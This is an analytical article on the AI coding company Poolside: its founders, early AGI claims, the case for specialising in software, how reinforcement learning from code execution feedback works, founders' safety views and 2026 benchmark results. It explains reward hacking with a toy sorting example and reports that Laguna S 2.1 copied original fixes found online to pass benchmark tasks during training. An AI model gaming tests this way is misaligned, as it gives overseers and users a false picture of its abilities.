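Pengming Wang and Nikolay Zinov both hold the title of founding engineer. They wrote *Poolside's journey to AGI*, a statement of the company's research beliefs, with Warner and Kant, which suggests that they have a say in Poolside's technical direction. The article does not describe their earlier careers. Contrary Research reports that Poolside hired researchers and engineers from DeepMind, Yandex, Amazon and Uber, among other places, but does not say who came from which company. If that is right, Poolside hired to fill the biggest gap in its founders' experience, since neither had trained a large foundation model.

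Paul St John, GitHub's former vice president of global sales, joined as chief revenue officer in April 2024, before Poolside had publicly released a product. By then each founder had brought in at least one senior person from his old company.

Poolside had 62 employees in October 2024, about 70 per cent of them in technical jobs, and about 150 in December 2025. It may have far fewer now, depending on how many of the 109 people in Dina's report accepted Nvidia's offer in August 2026.

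## What Poolside told the public in 2023, and how it has held up

Warner made Poolside's first big claims in May 2023, when he told Newcomer that the company was "going after narrow AGI through software and code" and that OpenAI was the only competitor it thought about. "Narrow AGI" is nearly contradictory, since AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He presumably meant a system that could do whatever a human programmer can, and wasn't promising much outside software.

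Warner called Copilot an "interface" and Poolside a "subsystem". He wasn't planning to compete with Copilot, and thought that it or Ghostwriter, an assistant from the coding company Replit, could become a customer. OpenAI already supplied Copilot's model, which helps to explain why he saw OpenAI as the company to beat. He was aiming for a model with a trillion parameters, almost six times as many as GPT-3.

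Two more descriptions followed in August, when the seed round reached $126m. *Former GitHub CTO Raises $126M to Build AGI for Software Creation* (Brescia and Effron, 2023), which introduced a podcast episode with Warner, praised the "code execution infrastructure" that Poolside was building. Brescia and Effron had led Redpoint's investment, so their praise counts for little, but the phrase is relevant to a later dispute about what the founders believed. Sifted described a tool for people who can't program. A teacher might ask in ordinary language for an app to help students learn, or a doctor for better appointment software. Sifted expected this to take years, and reported that in the short term Poolside was working on a model to help developers with tasks such as fixing bugs.

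In November the founders spoke at ai-PULSE, Scaleway's conference in Paris, which listed Warner's session as "The future of software is AI, the future of AI is software". According to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, they presented software as a starting point for models that could eventually reinvent many other industries. That is a much broader goal than the "narrow AGI" of May.

French Tech Journal also described the company as media shy and in stealth mode, meaning that it was working without revealing a product. Its chief executive had nonetheless taken news of its funding to a journalist. The founders were open about their goals but secretive about anything an outsider could check, and Poolside had released no model, paper or test score. With fewer than ten staff in August, it can't have had much to release, and ambitious goals help a company hire and raise money long before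 it has a product. Kant later told Latent Space that Poolside didn't publish research because a lab has to earn the right to spend time on papers by reaching the frontier, and until then it needs all its time to catch up.

### Why start with software?

Warner and Kant set out their argument on a page of Poolside's website called *Poolside's journey to AGI*, which is also the title of a later essay they wrote with Wang and Zinov. They argue that building a large piece of software takes a long series of dependent steps. A programmer has to understand the part of the world the software deals with, plan, reason, and compare designs. They think these abilities make up much of human intelligence, so an AI that mastered software would have most of what it needs for other work.

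Wang and colleagues add a practical argument. Experiments in software run entirely on computers, with no need for robots or laboratories. Software also sells, and Warner and Kant write that Poolside can pursue ambitious goals only if it survives for the long term. They therefore planned three steps:

1. Help developers to build software.
2. Let anyone build software, with the AI leading and the person assisting.
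3. Extend the same abilities to all other fields.

It is unclear how much of this page dates from 2023. Kant told Latent Space that Poolside published it in April 2023 and that the date on the website was wrong because of a migration, but there is no known dated copy from that year to confirm this. April also fits badly with Warner and Kant's statement on the page that they are very proud of the team they have assembled, since Kant recalls that shortly before incorporation the company was just the two founders and Garcia, with one more person due to join. They may have published a first version in April and revised it later.

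The main objection to the argument is that skill at code need not carry over to work that a computer can't check. A computer can run tests on a program, but not on a legal opinion, a management decision or a diagnosis that doctors can't confirm for years. A model trained on rewards from code may learn to plan and reason in general, or it may mostly learn to pass tests.

Kant replies that the skills do transfer. He told Latent Space that Laguna S 2.1 was great at researching questions on the web, though Poolside had never trained it for that, and that it did well in first runs of LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. Poolside hadn't checked those results carefully enough to publish them. He also said Poolside could add missing medical or legal knowledge later, once its models were among the best at coding.

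This is weak evidence because web research is fairly similar to a coding agent's usual work. Laguna was also trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, so its success in other fields may have little to do with its training on code.

The scores in Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) allow a rough test of whether coding skill carries over to other work. Laguna beats DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on all five software benchmarks. But DeepSeek's model wins by 55.9 to 49.7 on Toolathlon, which tests work across many kinds of application. This is consistent with coding skill carrying over only in part, though DeepSeek's model is 13 times the size of Laguna and may simply store more knowledge. Laguna did beat two other larger models on Toolathlon.

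Warner went further on Dare to Disrupt in 2024, saying that people were wrong to expect general-purpose AI to take over software, and that AI for software would prove more useful for general purposes. The founders were still making the case for specialising in May 2025, when *First Code, Then AGI* (Bronsdon, 2025) asked whether the usual approach to AGI was missing that step. So far, the general-purpose companies have done better at AI for software. In July 2026, Kant named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as the best in the world.

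### How RLCEF works

Reinforcement learning from code execution feedback was the founders' plan for overtaking general-purpose models. Warner and Kant describe a model that improves by completing millions of tasks in tens of thousands of real software projects. Each task goes roughly like this:

1. The developer copies a real project into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment on a server, and installs whatever the project needs to run.
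2. The developer sets a task with tests. One way is to take a change that a programmer once made, undo it, and ask the model to make it again. Poolside's largest source of software tasks for Laguna S 2.1 was about 38,000 real changes from some 17,000 projects.
3. The model makes several separate attempts. These differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random.
4. The sandbox builds each version of the project and runs the tests.
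5. A program turns each result into a reward, such as 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely.

Here is an invented example of the last two steps. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The average reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. A common method scores each attempt by subtracting this average from its reward:

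`passing attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75`

`failing attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25`

The algorithm then makes the choices in the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the choices in the six failing attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Passing attempts get more weight when they are rarer, so if only one had passed, its weight would have been 0.875.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always. Poolside first trains its models on worked examples, then uses reinforcement learning only for tasks they can't yet solve reliably.

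This also helps explain why the founders cared so much about the foundation model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so a weak model leaves it little to strengthen. A company could start from somebody else's foundation model instead of training its own, but Kant says that Meta's Llama was about the only open model available in April 2023.

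The method depends on the quality of its tests. If the task is to write a program that sorts numbers, and the only test is whether 3, 1, 2 comes out as 1, 2, 3, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will get the full reward, and training will encourage more cheating like it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Even good tests rarely measure whether code is easy to read or does what the customer wanted.

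Poolside had a version of the problem with Laguna S 2.1. At one point during training, an automated judge flagged more than half of the model's attempts on one family of benchmarks. The tasks came from public projects, and the model was finding the original fixes online and applying them. Poolside argues that a coding assistant should use solutions it finds online. That is reasonable at work, but on a benchmark the score then partly measures how well the model searches. Telling the model not to use such solutions generally brought the rate below 2 per cent, though this didn't work on two of the benchmarks. Poolside also blocked parts of the internet during reinforcement learning, when copying could have earned rewards.

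Tests can also fail good work. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna XS 2.1* describes patching some of the company's checking programs because they relied on outside services that limit how many requests they accept, which alone could make a correct solution fail.

### Was reinforcement learning the founding idea?

Wang and colleagues write that they built Poolside in April 2023 around the conviction that reinforcement learning would become the most important way to improve models. Kant told Latent Space the same, and said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not share this view at the time.

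Evidence from 2023 supports this only in part. Brescia and Effron's mention of "code execution infrastructure" fits, because RLCEF needs a system that can safely run enormous numbers of programs. A company training a model only on existing code would have much less use for one. But running code is also useful for testing a finished model, and they don't mention rewards or learning from results. In May, Warner stated his target as a number of parameters. Sifted's August report describes a language model trained on huge amounts of code and ordinary text, and doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

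Warner and Kant name RLCEF as their approach on the vision page, which would be the best evidence if someone could confirm its date. But they list "scale matters" among their beliefs there and don't rank reinforcement learning above it. The early work Kant describes in most detail is also ordinary model training. When the company had about five people, they spent three weeks on a bug in the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters.

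Reinforcement learning was very probably part of Poolside's plan by August 2023. The founders later said they had thought it mattered most, but by then much of the industry had come to agree.

Kant also understates how much others had done with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human ratings to make ChatGPT, and in 2022 researchers at Salesforce published CodeRL, a method for training a code model on the results of tests. Warner's claim on Dare to Disrupt that Poolside "pioneered" the technique therefore goes too far, though Poolside may have been early in building a company around it.

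### What the founders said about safety

The public material from 2023 contains almost nothing about safety or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On the vision page, Warner and Kant write about abundance, cheaper housing and better medicine, but not about misuse or keeping a very capable system under control. Neither Sifted's report nor French Tech Journal's summary of the ai-Pulse talk mentions safety. The omission is striking because Kant says the early website presented Poolside as wanting to be the first company to reach AGI.

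In 2024, Warner told Dare to Disrupt, "The Terminator scenario with AI is not a real one." He thought the real problems were the AI-driven bots behind much of the hostility on Twitter and dramatic changes to jobs. Both are real problems, but neither is relevant to whether people could lose control of a much more capable system, and he gave no argument that people couldn't. Such a brief dismissal is harder to accept from someone who forecast autonomous software within a couple of years.

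Kant was more careful in 2026. He told Latent Space that nobody knows whether the doomsday scenarios will happen, and that governments should discuss them separately from misuse. He opposed restricting open models at their current level of ability but accepted that there must be a level at which he would change his mind. An interviewer objected that it is better to be too cautious, because a company can't take back a released model. Kant preferred international agreement to limit particular capabilities over broad rules on which models may exist. He feared that broad rules would protect the biggest companies, as he believes the ban on cigarette advertising did, and admitted that this view suited his own company.

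### The aims of 2023 and the models of 2026

Sifted was right that the work would take years. Poolside had models called Malibu in 2025, according to its *Release notes*, but it did not offer any models to a broad audience until April 2026. The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model that punches well above its size* (2026) reports that until then the company had focused on government and public-sector customers. Development sped up after that. The *Laguna M.1 XS.2 Technical Report* states that Poolside built the smaller of its two April models from scratch in five weeks.

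None of the models whose size Poolside has disclosed comes near a trillion parameters. The largest, Laguna M.1 from April, has 225 billion. The difference in computing is larger still, because Laguna S 2.1 uses only 8 billion of its 118 billion parameters for each token. Poolside's models page gives its training data as 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to:

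`6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^24 operations`

That is less than an eightieth of the estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 for Warner's trillion-parameter model.

Poolside published the scores below in July 2026. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests models on long tasks they carry out by typing commands, and DeepSWE tests them on longer programming tasks that are hard to solve partially.

| Model | Parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE |
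|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 88.8 | 73.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 88.3 | 69.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | 88.0 | 70.0 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 70.2 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1.6 trillion | 64.0 | 9.0 |
| Laguna XS 2.1 | 33 billion | 33.4 | 0.3 |

The companies used different software to run their models, so small differences mean little. Still, Laguna S 2.1 is a very good model for its size, but it is a long way behind OpenAI, the one competitor Warner said he thought about. Its lead over DeepSeek's much larger model shows that a trillion parameters was a poor target on its own. Kimi K3's scores suggest that size still helps a company that also does the other parts of model development well.

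Poolside attributes the jump from XS 2.1 to S 2.1 mostly to the training that came after the model had learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning. Kant says this made the model more persistent, and that it checks its work and backs out of mistakes. That would support the founders' early bet, but the comparison can't prove it, because S 2.1 also has more than three times as many parameters as XS 2.1 and Poolside trained it on twice as many tokens.

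In its July press release, Poolside (2026) called Laguna S 2.1 "the West's most capable open-weight model", meaning the best Western model that anyone can download. That claim held for less than three months, until *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced Meta's 816-billion-parameter model. Poolside had started training a much larger Laguna M in July, and Kant expected the run to take 39 days, but in late November the company's models page still listed S 2.1 as its strongest.

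The "subsystem" idea has worked out better, though in a way the founders hadn't planned. Programmers can use Laguna inside OpenCode, Cline and several other companies' coding tools, much as Warner imagined, though Laguna sometimes makes mistakes with tools that differ slightly from Poolside's own. Kant says that he and Warner started considering open models only at the beginning of 2026, and that they could change course because they weren't at the frontier. He now says he would rather see 100 companies building foundation models than five, even if Poolside were one of the five.

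Poolside is still mainly working on its first step, helping developers. It has a web chat for people who don't program, and Laguna can build a good deal from a short request. In one demonstration it started with an empty folder and in 50 minutes wrote a simple browser engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. But the request specified JavaScript, a canvas and an iframe, so the person who typed it already knew how to program. The teacher and the doctor in Sifted's report would have needed to ask for an app without knowing those terms.
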